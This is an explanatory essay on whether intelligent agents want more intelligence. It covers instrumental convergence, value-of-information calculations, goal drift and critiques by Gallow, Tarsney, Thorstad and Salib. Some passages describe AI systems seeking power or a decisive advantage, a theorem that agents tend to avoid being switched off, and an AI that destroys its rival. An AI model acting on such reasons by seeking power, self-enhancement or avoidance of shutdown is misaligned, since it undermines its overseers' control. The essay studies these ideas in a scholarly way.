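# Does intelligence make an agent want more intelligence, and does curiosity make minds smarter?

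## What the two questions ask

Intelligence is, roughly, the capacity to learn, reason and solve problems. Curiosity is a motive to find things out for the sake of finding out. Human beings seem unusual among animals in seeking greater intelligence, and the most intelligent people often seem the most curious. These everyday observations suggest that intelligence and curiosity are related to each other and to self-improvement. The subject also matters for artificial intelligence, because Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom have famously argued that nearly any goal gives a capable system a reason to improve its own mind.

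Both observations rest mostly on anecdote. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, calls the human desire for new capacities "as ancient as our species itself". But his oldest examples concern longer life rather than greater intelligence, such as the Sumerian king Gilgamesh's search for a herb that would make him immortal. The wish for a better mind appears late in Bostrom's history, for instance in a 1923 essay in which the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane imagined using genetics to make people taller, healthier and smarter. For curiosity, the usual example is Albert Einstein. Popular Science's *Quotable Einstein* (2003) quotes him as saying, "I have no special talent. I am only passionately curious," and Conversational Leadership's *Passionately curious* traces the line to a letter of March 1952 to Carl Seelig. Taken literally, the remark credits curiosity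 for what other people credited to talent, but it is one man's modest description of himself.

Both questions are about cause and effect. The first is whether intelligence makes an agent want more intelligence. To test this, one would raise an agent's intelligence, leave everything else about it unchanged, and see whether it put more effort into becoming more intelligent. Comparing humans with chimpanzees falls far short of this test, since humans also have language, schools and much else. The second question is whether curiosity makes a mind more intelligent. To test this, one would take two minds that differ only in how curious they are, wait, and see whether the more curious one had become better at learning and reasoning, as well as better informed.

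### Information, knowledge, capacity and tools

Being better informed and being better at reasoning are easy to run together. Suppose a good club chess player has a match next month, and somebody offers her a book of openings (the standard sequences of first moves), a stronger memory, and a chess computer. She might want any of four things:

- **Information.** She looks up the reply to one move that her opponent likes, uses it, and forgets it.
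- **Knowledge.** She studies the book until she understands its positions and can recall them years later.
- **Greater capacity.** A stronger memory would help her with this book, with the next one, and with Spanish verbs. This is cognitive enhancement: a lasting gain in an agent's own capacity to learn, reason or decide.
- **A clever tool.** The computer finds better moves than she ever will. She would have its strength at her disposal while her own mind stayed as it was.

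An agent can want information, cognitive enhancement or technology without wanting the other two. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) treats them as distinct things to seek and adds that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for intelligence of its own. For example, a correspondence chess player whose organiser allows computer help during play has less reason to want a better memory.

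There is no sharp line between knowledge and capacity, because years of study also teach a person how to study. A workable test is whether the gain carries over to tasks that the learning did not cover. The distinction matters because curiosity aims at knowledge. A child who asks why the sky is blue wants an explanation, not a better brain. Even conclusive proof that intelligent people are curious would therefore not show whether they want to be more intelligent.

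### Ends, means and machines

A final want is for something for its own sake, while an instrumental want is for something that helps to get something else. The chess player may want a stronger memory to win, because she likes the idea of having one, or both. An instrumental want doesn't require an inner urge. Bostrom's example is filing a tax return, which many people have good reason to do without having a drive to do so.

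Curiosity, as defined above, is a final want. The behaviour it produces can have other causes, so the neutral word for that behaviour is "information-seeking". If the player reads through her opponent's old games the night before the match, she is seeking information, but she may not be curious. One test is whether she would keep reading if the match were cancelled. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, distinguishes more finely among three senses of curiosity in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*.

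Whether a machine can want anything is disputed. The online *Resources for Chapter 3* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of advanced AI, count a system as wanting an outcome if it reliably steers towards it, anticipating obstacles and adapting as circumstances change, whether or not it feels anything. A companion page, *The Road to Wanting*, finds the simplest "wantlike" behaviour in thermostats and amoebas, and none in rocks. A chess program also qualifies, since a program that wins however its opponent moves is reliably steering the board towards checkmate, as *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* points out. But the same program does nothing when the opponent tips the board over, so any want it has is limited to legal moves.

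Some writers think the word is misleading. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, regrets that "goal" covers both the drives of evolved creatures, which persist from one situation to the next, and the narrow targets of digital systems. *Machine wanting* (2013) argues that wants are physical things or events, that no chain of pure logic can end in one, and so that a machine of pure logic will never want anything. This argument doesn't rule out wants in machines with a different physical structure. The behavioural sense is enough for asking what an agent would do if it could have more memory, but it doesn't settle whether the agent has feelings.

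### Improving and being improved

Minds can also become more capable without wanting to. Children go to school because their parents and the law require it. Natural selection enlarged the human brain over millions of years, and no ancestor had to wish for it. In a training run, the developer, not the program, decides to run a procedure that adjusts the program until it performs better. O'Reilly's *AI's desire* makes this point with AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. AlphaGo's training looked very much like practice, but O'Reilly could not imagine a program deciding that it wanted to play the piano better and sitting down to practise.

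Self-improvement is cognitive enhancement that the agent itself brings about, whether or not it meant to. Someone who plays chess every evening for love of the game may grow sharper without aiming to. If curiosity makes minds smarter, it presumably works in the same way, with the agent seeking answers and gaining capacity as a by-product. Curiosity could therefore be a mechanism of self-improvement even in creatures that have no desire for greater intelligence.

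### Why curiosity and intelligence might go together

Suppose a survey finds that more curious people score higher on intelligence tests. Four causal arrangements would produce that result, and they differ in what would happen if someone changed one trait and left everything else the same.

| What causes what | How it might work | If curiosity alone rose | If intelligence alone rose |
|---|---|---|---|
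| Intelligence causes curiosity | People who find answers easily come to enjoy looking for them | Intelligence stays put | Curiosity rises |
| Curiosity causes intelligence | People who ask more questions get more practice in thinking | Intelligence rises | Curiosity stays put |
| Each feeds the other | Both of the above | Intelligence rises | Curiosity rises |
| A third thing causes both | A home full of books and talk encourages both | Intelligence stays put | Curiosity stays put |

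A survey taken at a single moment cannot distinguish between these. It yields a correlation coefficient, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1. Researchers compute *r* by expressing each person's two scores as distances above or below the average, in units of the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread), multiplying each person's two numbers together, and averaging the products. An *r* of 0 means the traits have no straight-line relation, and 1 means that either predicts the other perfectly. The square of *r* is the share of the variation in one trait that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.2 corresponds to 4% and 0.8 to 64%.

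Intelligence and schooling can each affect the other. Deary, Cox and Hill (2021), in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, report correlations as high as 0.8 between intelligence test scores at about age 11 and national examination results at 16. They judge that intelligence probably leads people into longer and more complex education, and that education has a small effect on intelligence in return. The correlation alone can't establish the direction or relative size of these effects. Measuring both traits early and again later helps to separate them, because causes precede their effects. Deliberately changing one trait helps more, but nobody knows how to raise a person's intelligence without changing anything else about them.

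### Measuring intelligence

Psychologists measure people's intelligence with sets of varied tests. The IQ scale sets the population's average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so about two people in three score between 85 and 115. People who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on all the others, and a single common factor, *g*, accounts for about 40% of the differences in performance. Scores are also stable over time, and Deary and colleagues give a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7 between scores at 11 and at around 80. They also say that nobody knows what *g* is. An IQ has meaning only as a ranking of a person among other people. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* makes the related point that *g* describes a sample of a population and does not measure how general any one agent's abilities are.

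Researchers have looked for a similar factor in animals, usually called general learning ability. In mice, a common factor accounts for 38–43% of the variation across five learning tasks, according to Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*. In their own study of 22 pigeons, they found one factor when they left out a reaction-time task and two when they included it. Performance on several tasks may be correlated only because all of them draw on the same narrow skill, such as learning by association, as *General cognitive performance declines with female age* notes. *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* (2020) warns that the usual statistics can also produce a spurious factor when researchers misapply them. Comparing species is harder still. Flaim and Blaisdell point out that a simple association task is related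 to the general factor in mice and birds, but a similar task was unrelated to IQ in an early study of children.

Developers mostly measure machine intelligence with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. A high score may reflect long training on similar tasks, so the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, given what a system already knows and how much experience it has had. *Intelligence across humans and machines* compares his definition with those from psychology and finds them closely similar. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* casts doubt on whether any single number can adequately measure intelligence, because AI systems are superhuman at some things but make errors that few humans would make.

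Two kinds of machine matter most for questions about curiosity and wants. A reinforcement learning agent is a program that acts in an environment, such as a game, and receives a numerical reward depending on what happens. It adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can over time. A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers trained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Developers usually train it further, often by reinforcement learning, to follow instructions and carry out tasks.

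### Two theses about intelligence and wants

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that an agent of almost any intelligence, high or low, could in principle have almost any final goal. A brilliant mind might care only about calculating the digits of pi. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which can serve any goal. He allows some exceptions in extreme cases. A very simple system could not have a very complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which combinations are possible, not which are common or easy to build. If it is right, intelligence alone does not guarantee curiosity or a final goal of becoming more intelligent.

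The instrumental convergence thesis fills part of the gap. It holds that agents with very different final wants would share certain instrumental wants, because some things are useful for almost any purpose. Bostrom counts cognitive enhancement among them, and in his view more intelligent agents are more likely to recognise such reasons. Together, the theses allow a system to seek greater intelligence without valuing it for its own sake. Peter Salib, a legal scholar, disagrees, arguing in Lawfare's *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that the incentives are more complicated. Human evidence is also an imperfect test of Bostrom's thesis, because by intelligence he means skill at finding means to ends, which an IQ test captures only in part. A study of IQ could therefore fail to find any desire for greater intelligence without refuting his thesis.

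### What evidence can show about minds unlike ours

Bostrom suggests that humans form one small cluster in the space of possible minds, where even the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours. Theoretical argument generalizes furthest beyond that cluster, because a valid argument applies to every mind that satisfies its premises. But it cannot establish which actual minds satisfy them.

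Studies of people examine minds that certainly have wants, and can follow the same people for decades. How far a finding extends to other minds depends on its cause. If bright people are curious because quick thinking makes finding out more rewarding, something similar might hold for a machine, but it probably would not if they are curious because they grew up among books. Experiments with animals add other species and allow firmer control, since an experimenter can decide how a mouse grows up. But every animal is a product of evolution that needs food and can die. Eric Drexler, a researcher on future technologies, argues in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* that people expect any intelligent system to preserve itself and pursue its own goals because they are familiar with evolved minds.

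Learning machines allow the cleanest test of whether curiosity makes a mind smarter, because a programmer can give one copy of an agent a reward for novelty, withhold it from another, and keep everything else identical. A single machine that learned well without such a reward would refute the claim that all learning requires curiosity. If the reward does improve learning, that result holds only for that program in that environment, and "curiosity" means only the formula the programmer wrote for the reward.

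Language models are closer to the systems that the self-improvement argument is about, but their statements about wanting more intelligence are hard to interpret. They learned from human writing, in which many people wish they were smarter, so a model that expresses this wish may be repeating what people wrote. A model's behavior when it has a real opportunity to increase its own abilities is better evidence, provided that nobody has instructed it to take the opportunity.

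## The argument that almost any goal gives a reason to become more intelligent

The argument began as a claim about what machines could do. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good published an essay about an "ultraintelligent" machine, defined as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than any person could. That machine could design an even better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

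Good's argument doesn't require the machine to want to design better machines, since its owners could tell it to. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Stephen Omohundro, an American computer scientist, gave a reason why a machine would want to improve itself. A system with a goal picks the actions that serve the goal best, and one possible action is rewriting its own software. Some changes would damage the system, but a good change helps with everything it does afterwards. Omohundro therefore expected goal-seeking systems to look hard for good changes and to study themselves to find them. He called this a drive, and Bostrom quotes his definition of drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

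Bostrom preferred to speak of reasons, and his version is very short. Better reasoning tends to improve an agent's decisions, and better decisions make the agent more likely to get what it finally wants. One would therefore expect many kinds of intelligent agent to want cognitive enhancement as a means. Written out in full, the argument needs rather more than this:

1. The agent has final wants, and still has decisions to make that bear on them.
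2. The enhancement would improve some of those decisions.
3. The enhancement would leave the agent's final wants as they are.
4. The improvement is worth more to the agent than the enhancement costs, and more than anything else it could do with the same time and resources.
5. The agent recognises all this and acts on it.

The list doesn't include what the agent ultimately wants, so the argument seems to apply equally well to an agent that collects stamps and one that calculates pi. Greater intelligence most obviously helps an agent recognise its reason to become more intelligent. An agent that feared an upgrade would change its goals would have a reason to refuse it. But most of the dispute is about how much an enhancement would improve the agent's decisions and whether that improvement would outweigh the drawbacks.

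### Why free information never hurts

There is a theorem behind the idea that knowing more leads to better decisions. Good proved it in 1967, in a short paper called *On the Principle of Total Evidence*. Suppose that an agent must choose one action from several, and that it gives every possible result a number, the utility, which measures how much it wants that result. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible results, with each result weighted by its probability. Write EU(*a*) for the expected utility of action *a*, and EU(*a* | *e*) for its expected utility once the agent has observed *e*. Then:

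Σₑ P(*e*) · maxₐ EU(*a* | *e*)  ≥  maxₐ EU(*a*)

The right-hand side is what the agent can expect if it takes the best action straight away. The left-hand side is what it can expect if it looks first and then takes the best action given what it observes, averaged over the possible observations. The left-hand side is always at least as large, because the agent could look and then do what it was going to do anyway, which would give it exactly the right-hand side, and choosing the best action for each observation can't do worse than that.

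The value of information is the difference between the two sides. As Bostrom notes, it is never negative, and it is zero for information that the agent knows will never affect a decision.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions. Getting the information must use up no time, money or other resources, and must not remove any of the agent's options. The agent must update its probabilities correctly on what it learns, and then choose the best action. It must not want or avoid knowledge for its own sake. Other agents must not be able to read its mind and act on what they find.

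Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* describes a case in which the assumption about other agents fails and it is worth giving something up to stay ignorant. An agent wants only paperclips, and a predictor that has studied its program is never wrong about what it will do. The agent will soon be able to give the predictor one paperclip. If the predictor foresaw that the agent would do so, the agent has already received 100. Before making that choice, the agent can give up 90 paperclips to avoid hearing the prediction.

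If the agent does hear whether the 100 paperclips arrived, giving one away can't change the answer, so it has no reason to give one. The predictor will have foreseen the refusal, and the agent ends up with nothing. Now suppose the agent gives up 90 paperclips to stay ignorant, and follows the rule of choosing whichever act it would be gladdest to learn it had chosen. It will then give one away, because doing so is a sure sign that the 100 arrived, and it ends up with 100 − 90 − 1 = 9. An agent that could commit in advance to giving the paperclip would keep the 90 and end up with 99. This case is contrived, but ignorance can also help in ordinary situations. For example, robbers have little reason to threaten a bank clerk who they know has never learned the combination of the safe.

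### The value of thinking longer

Good's theorem is about new observations, but much of intelligence is getting more out of old ones. A chess player can see the whole board, so ten more minutes of thought can only show her what follows from the position. The ideal reasoner in Good's proof would gain nothing from those ten minutes, because it already knows everything that follows from what it knows.

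Around 1990, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out how to calculate the value of further thinking, as part of a theory of metareasoning, or reasoning about how to reason. They treated a computation as an action. Its value is the expected utility of what the agent would do after the computation, minus the expected utility of what it would do now, minus the utility lost to the time it takes. Thinking more about a move therefore has no value if it cannot change the move, and has negative value if a clock is running.

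Estimating the value of a computation itself takes computation, and deciding whether to make the estimate takes more. Russell and Wefald cut this regress short with approximations, such as judging each step of thought as if the agent were going to act immediately after it. That approximation misses the value of two steps that change the decision only when taken together. Good's guarantee also doesn't hold for limited reasoners, who can misjudge the value of a line of thought and reason their way out of a good move. But even for them, the value of a faster or more accurate mind is how much it improves their later choices, minus the resources used to get it.

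### What an upgrade is worth

For example, one of two boxes holds 100 units of something an agent wants, and the other is empty. The agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the prize is in the left box. If it has to choose without looking, it takes the left box, which is worth 60 units on average.

Now suppose the agent can shake the boxes and form an opinion, or "reading", about which one is full. The reading is correct with probability *r*, whichever box holds the prize. The agent's choice is worth 100*r* if it follows the reading and 60 if it ignores it, so the reading is useless unless *r* exceeds 0.6. At *r* = 0.55, for example, the prize is still about 55% likely to be in the left box even when the reading points to the right one, so the agent would go left regardless. At *r* = 0.8, a reading that points to the right box makes that box about 73% likely to hold the prize. The agent should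 then switch, and its choice is worth 80 on average over all possible readings.

An upgrade that raised *r* from 0.8 to 0.9 would be worth 10 per decision. If the upgrade costs 50, the agent has its money back after five decisions and makes a profit from the sixth. With only three such choices ahead of it, the agent should turn the upgrade down. The calculation comes out differently for agents that start from different levels of accuracy:

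| Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain per decision | Decisions needed to profit from an upgrade costing 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0 | No number is enough |
| 0.55 | 0.65 | 5 | More than 10 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 10 | More than 5 |
| 0.95 | 1.00 | 5 | More than 10 |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 1 | More than 50 |

If we measure intelligence by accuracy, an agent's reason to improve first strengthens and then fades as its accuracy rises. The least accurate agent gains nothing from its upgrade because even the more accurate reading would not change its decision, and the most accurate agent has almost nothing left to gain.

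The stakes and the agent's patience matter as much as its accuracy. If the full box held 1,000 units, improving accuracy from 0.8 to 0.9 would gain the agent 100 units per decision, and the first decision would make up for what it gave up to upgrade. Suppose instead that the agent gives each decision only 80% of the weight of the one before. The gains are then worth 10, 8, 6.4 and so on. Even if the decisions never end, these gains add up to only 50, which is never more than what the agent gave up. Two equally intelligent agents could therefore disagree about whether to upgrade, because the reason to do so depends on what they must give up, how many decisions lie ahead, how much those decisions matter, and how much room for improvement is left.

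The example favours the sceptic in one respect, because a reading cannot be more than 100% accurate. In real life, a more intelligent agent may discover new problems worth solving, so the room for improvement may not shrink as it does at the bottom of the table. Intelligence might also reduce the drawbacks of the next upgrade, particularly for an agent that can do the engineering itself, as in Good's story. Gallow is wary of this last idea because a drawback is something an agent doesn't want. Anyone who claims that enhancement would have few drawbacks for a superintelligence is therefore already assuming something about its desires.

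### When an agent has little reason to improve

Bostrom lists a number of exceptions, and the two-box example explains most of them. One is an agent with reliable advisers. If an adviser who is right 90% of the time charges 2 per decision, the agent can average 88 per decision after the fee without improving itself. Upgrading its own reading to 90% accuracy would save it only the fee, so with an upgrade costing 50, it would need more than 25 decisions to come out ahead.

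Knowledge and intelligence also take time and effort to acquire, and resources to store and run. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt. The larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. Once settled, it has little use for a brain, which takes a lot of energy to maintain. Natural selection, rather than any reasoning by the sea squirt, favoured less intelligence in this case.

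Some agents want to stay ignorant of certain things. A person may prefer not to know how a novel ends, or whether she carries the gene for an incurable disease. Other agents have strategic reasons to know less, because what they know affects how others respond to them, as in the case of the paperclip agent.

Even becoming more rational may not be worth the effort. Philosophers often defend the rules of probability with a "Dutch book", a set of bets that guarantees a loss to anyone who breaks them. Suppose an agent thinks rain tomorrow is 60% likely and also thinks no rain is 60% likely. A bookmaker can sell it two tickets for 60 each, one that pays 100 if it rains and one that pays 100 if it doesn't. The agent spends 120 and is certain to get back only 100. But Bostrom points out that an agent that expects to meet no such bookmakers, or that never bets, loses little by having some inconsistent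 beliefs and avoids the effort of finding them. All these kinds of reasons often apply to people, so human reluctance to be enhanced need not be a failure of reasoning.

At the other extreme, Bostrom describes an agent that would have a very strong reason to improve itself. Its goals are more or less unbounded, so it can always achieve more of what it wants, as with calculating digits of pi. It is also in a position to become the first superintelligence, which might give it a decisive advantage over everyone else and let it shape the future as it liked. In terms of the boxes, the prizes are enormous and the decisions go on almost indefinitely, so nearly any upgrade is worth what the agent must give up for it.

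The reason is so strong here because of the agent's goals and circumstances. An equally intelligent agent whose only goal was to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible would not stop to improve itself because, as Gallow observes, that would only delay the milk. But a limited goal does not always limit an agent's efforts. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to check that there really are 32, and then check again. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but the agent will go on checking if it has nothing better to do and gives up nothing by using the resources. Greater intelligence might also help it check. The milk agent differs only because delay works against its goal.

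### How far self-modification could go

For enhancement to have the enormous value of Bostrom's special case, large improvements must also be available. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, leaves aside whether intelligent systems would try to improve themselves and asks how far they could get. He starts from a formula in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's book of 2014:

d*I*/d*t* = *O* / *R*

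Here *I* is intelligence, and the left-hand side is how fast it is growing. *O* is the effort put into improving the system, and *R* is "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement. If a system puts a fixed share of its intelligence into improving itself, *O* rises as *I* rises. With constant resistance, intelligence then grows exponentially, which is Good's explosion. But resistance might also rise in proportion to intelligence, because the system finds the easy improvements first and has to search longer for each later one. The two increases would then cancel out, and intelligence would grow at a steady rate instead of exploding, even if the system were trying to improve itself the whole time.

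Benthall tries to judge which of these is more realistic by looking at prediction, on the grounds that getting better at predicting is part of becoming more intelligent. Ideally, a predictor starts with a prior, a probability for each hypothesis before it has seen any data, and then uses Bayes' rule to update the prior on the data. It can improve in four ways. It can calculate more accurately, but only until the calculation is perfect. It can calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware. A better prior would help, but the prior is what the predictor believed before it had any evidence, so it has no intelligent way of choosing a better one. Better data would also help, with no obvious ceiling, but the data have to come from the outside world. Benthall concludes that a predictor would not get very far by rewriting its own program, and that it would mainly need hardware and data.

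The two boxes show what he means. If the rattle of a box is so faint that even a perfect listener would be right only 85% of the time, thinking better cannot raise *r* above 0.85. The agent that now manages 0.8 can therefore gain at most 5 per decision from thinking better, and would have to open a lid to gain more.

Benthall says that his argument is not decisive, and one gap in it is that a ceiling could exist without being near. In chess, all the relevant data are on the board and in the rules, so the difference between a beginner and a champion is almost entirely in processing. Programs have kept improving at chess for decades without learning anything new about how the pieces move. His argument is also more relevant to Good's explosion than to what an agent would want. An agent that ran out of ways to rewrite itself could still want a faster computer and more data.

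### From useful to pursued

In his instrumental convergence thesis, Bostrom infers that if something would help with many goals, many agents are likely to pursue it. Two philosophers have objected that this doesn't follow. Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him with his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the money less than the time it would take and might well fail. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes "goal realization", the claim that something would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals, from "goal pursuit", the claim that a wide range of agents would pursue it.

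To test the claim about pursuit, Gallow imagines a superintelligent and perfectly rational agent whose desires nobody knows anything about. He represents these desires by assigning each "world", or complete way that things might turn out, a random number for how much the agent likes it. The expected number is the same for every world, high numbers are as likely as equally low ones, and each world's number is independent of the others. He then asks what such an agent would probably do.

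An agent with random desires is equally likely to prefer either of two acts. With three or more acts, it is more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. If an act leads to one world for certain, its expected utility is a single random number, which may be very high or very low. If an act might lead to any of four worlds with equal probability, its expected utility is the average of four random numbers, and averages tend to lie near the middle. If desires are normally distributed, the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of its results, which is 1 for the certain act and 0.5 for the one with four possible results. The highest of several expected utilities is usually an extreme value, so the agent chooses the certain act more often. The effect can be modest. In Gallow's example with three acts, the agent chooses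 them with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

This slightly counts against cognitive enhancement, because an agent cannot easily foresee what it will choose once it is cleverer, so enhancing itself seems to leave more to chance. Gallow concludes that there is no reason to think the agent is more likely than not to enhance itself.

He does find that his agent favours choices that lead to further choices. Suppose there are ten prizes, one a day, and the agent can take today's or wait. Today's prize has a 10% chance of being the best of the ten, so the agent waits with a probability of 90%.

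That result supports a strong reply to Gallow's conclusion. His model includes no act like cognitive enhancement, which puts an agent in a better position to act later. He shows that any two options are equally likely to be preferred, but in a decision with several stages those options are complete plans, and the question about enhancement concerns only the first step. Suppose that an agent can bring about either of two outcomes as it is, or any of ten others after an upgrade. If the values it assigns to the outcomes are random and independent, Gallow's result holds for any two of its twelve plans, and each plan is equally likely to be the best. Ten of the twelve begin with the upgrade, so the agent will upgrade with a probability of about 83%. Real enhancements are like this only if they expand what an agent can achieve by enough to outweigh the unpredictability that Gallow mentions, and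 his theorems don't settle whether they do.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes the idea of a wider reach precise. He describes an agent's position by the set of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes. In the two-box case, an agent with no reading can give itself a 60% chance of the prize by going left, a 40% chance by going right, or anything in between by tossing a suitably weighted coin. With a reading that is right 80% of the time, it can get an 80% chance by following the reading and a 20% chance by doing the opposite. A reading that is right 90% of the time widens the range to between 10% and 90%. An agent that wanted to avoid the prize would benefit from these improvements just as much as one that wanted it, so this is a small example of convergence between opposite goals.

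Tarsney then gives the agent random goals, using weaker assumptions than Gallow's. He treats all outcomes alike and allows every assignment of utilities except indifference to everything. He proves that if one position offers every lottery that another offers, and more, a random agent is more likely to choose the larger set. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, as it does with the boxes, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and would even take a small risk to get it. Gaining information never shrinks the set of lotteries, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. Tarsney applies this to cognitive self-improvement too, when it lets an agent extract more information from the evidence it already has. The argument is closely related to Good's theorem and, like it, assumes that the information is free.

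The theorems no longer apply when an upgrade uses up resources. An agent that has spent 50 units on sharper hearing can no longer reach any outcome in which it still has those units. Neither the set of lotteries available with the upgrade nor the set available without it contains the other. Tarsney accepts that most real choices involve trade-offs like this, and he proves that no measure of power could rank every pair of positions for agents whose goals are unknown.

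His proof uses two positions an agent could be in. With four possible outcomes, an agent in the first position can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that would be content with anything except one disaster prefers the first position, because it can rule the disaster out. An agent that cares only about achieving one outcome prefers the second, where its chance of success is 1/2 instead of 1/3. Nobody can say which position most agents would choose without knowing something about which kind of agent is more common.

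The gap matters less for an agent with a good chance of nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost any goal makes such power attractive, unless the agent's prospects are already very good or seeking it would mean giving up a great deal. Tarsney's conclusion is close to Bostrom's special case, though he reaches it by a different argument. He thinks instrumental convergence may be of relatively little help in predicting what agents will do in a world with many rivals of similar strength, where none can hope for absolute power and trying for it is dangerous.

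Gallow and Tarsney reach such different results partly because they disagree about what an outcome is. Gallow counts the agent's own choices as part of the outcome, since an agent may care about how it gets what it wants. Winning a prize after an upgrade and winning it without one are then different outcomes, each with its own random value, so the outcomes available with the upgrade never include those available without it, or the reverse. In Tarsney's treatment of information, an agent that learns something and ignores it ends up with the same outcome as if it had never learned it. His approach suits an agent that cares only about results, while Gallow's suits one that also cares about means, as people sometimes do. Neither shows that a real machine's desires would be anything like random. Gallow grants this assumption for the sake of argument, and Tarsney says he has offered no defence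 of it.

Thorstad's main objection is that agents usually have several goals at once. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. He is arguing against the claim that artificial agents would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity, which is far stronger than the claim that they would want to be more intelligent. An agent could improve its memory without hurting anyone. The example therefore gives little reason to think that an agent would refuse an easy, harmless upgrade, but good reason to doubt that most agents would pursue intelligence no matter what else they had to sacrifice.

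Thorstad also criticises arguments that work by counting options. His main example is a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In their model, an agent moves between states and collects rewards, and for most ways of distributing the rewards, it does better by keeping its options open. Being switched off would put it in a single state it can't leave, so it will tend to avoid that.

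Thorstad replaces the "off" state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can wander through but never leave, where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. By Turner's reasoning, most agents should now prefer Dreamland to staying active. If they really would, designers could easily remove the danger by offering every machine a Dreamland. If a sensible agent would instead see that Dreamland's states are much the same, then the number of states was never a good guide to what an agent would do. The 83% in the upgrade example depends on the same sort of counting. If the ten outcomes that the upgrade makes possible are so alike that the agent values them equally, they should count as one, and the probability that it upgrades falls from 83% to 33%.

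## Why a capable agent might decline to improve itself

The calculations so far apply to an agent that wants the same things after an upgrade as before. An upgrade might instead cause goal drift, an unintended change in the agent's final goals. The agent would then have a better mind but would no longer use it to pursue its original goals.

In the two-box example, an agent whose reading is right 80% of the time makes choices worth 80 each on average, and an upgrade to 90% accuracy raises that to 90. Suppose the upgrade uses no resources but has a probability *p* of causing goal drift, after which the agent's choices are worth nothing by its original goal. The upgraded agent's choices are then worth 90(1 − *p*) each on average by that goal, which is more than 80 only if *p* is below 1/9, or about 11%.

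Having more decisions ahead helps an agent recover the resources spent on an upgrade, but it doesn't raise the highest risk of goal drift the agent should accept. Drift spoils every later decision, so the possible loss grows as fast as the possible gain. The limit depends instead on how much the upgrade improves each decision. If each decision is worth *V* without the upgrade and *W* with it, provided the goal survives, the agent should accept only if the probability of drift, *p*, is less than 1 − *V*/*W*.

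| Value per decision before | Value per decision after, if the goal survives | Highest acceptable risk of drift |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 90 | 33% |
| 80 | 90 | 11% |
| 95 | 100 | 5% |
| 99 | 100 | 1% |
| 80 | 800 | 90% |

An agent that already does well should therefore be very cautious, unless the upgrade would let it win much larger prizes, as in the last row. Partial drift should deter it less. If the changed agent picked boxes at random, its choices would still yield 50 per decision under the original goal, and the limit would rise from 11% to 25%.

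Repeated upgrades are riskier. If each carries a 5% chance of drift, the original goal has about a 60% chance of surviving ten of them. In the box example, even five upgrades are too many. Perfect accuracy is worth 100, but with a 77% chance of keeping the goal, the expected value is 77, less than the 80 the agent started with. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion would involve many rounds of improvement, so a small risk in each round could add up to a large one.

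### An improved successor as a rival

The calculation doesn't determine how large *p* is. In his paper for Lawfare, Salib argues that for AI systems it is large enough to deter most of them from improving themselves. He starts from the standard argument that machines much smarter than people would endanger them. It assumes that Bostrom's two theses are right, that agents would want certain things as means, including resources and self-protection, and that alignment (getting a system to want what its maker wants) is hard. Salib then supposes that the maker is a machine. If the assumptions are right, an improved system threatens the system that made it for the same reasons that it threatens people.

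In his simplest case, an AI that makes paperclips builds a separate, more powerful AI and tells it to collect steel. The new machine starts to dismantle the old one's hardware, and destroys the old one when it resists. Giving both machines the same goal might not help. Developers train a system with an objective function, a formula that scores what it does, and the formula usually credits only the system's own results. A successor trained to make as many paperclips as it can would therefore compete with the original for metal.

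To avoid this, the two machines could share a single score, or the first machine could edit its own code and become the second. Salib thinks this could still fail because of goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns to pursue something that merely accompanied a high score during training. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests with keys, where chests always outnumbered keys. When they then gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

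The paperclip AI may likewise have learned to want to bend metal, if bending metal earned its reward. Retraining it to make more paperclips might produce a system that wants to cast them in moulds instead. The new system would make more paperclips, but it would fail by the standards of the one that agreed to the retraining. The original can't easily copy its real goal into the new system, because that goal is spread over billions of numerical settings that nobody knows how to interpret.

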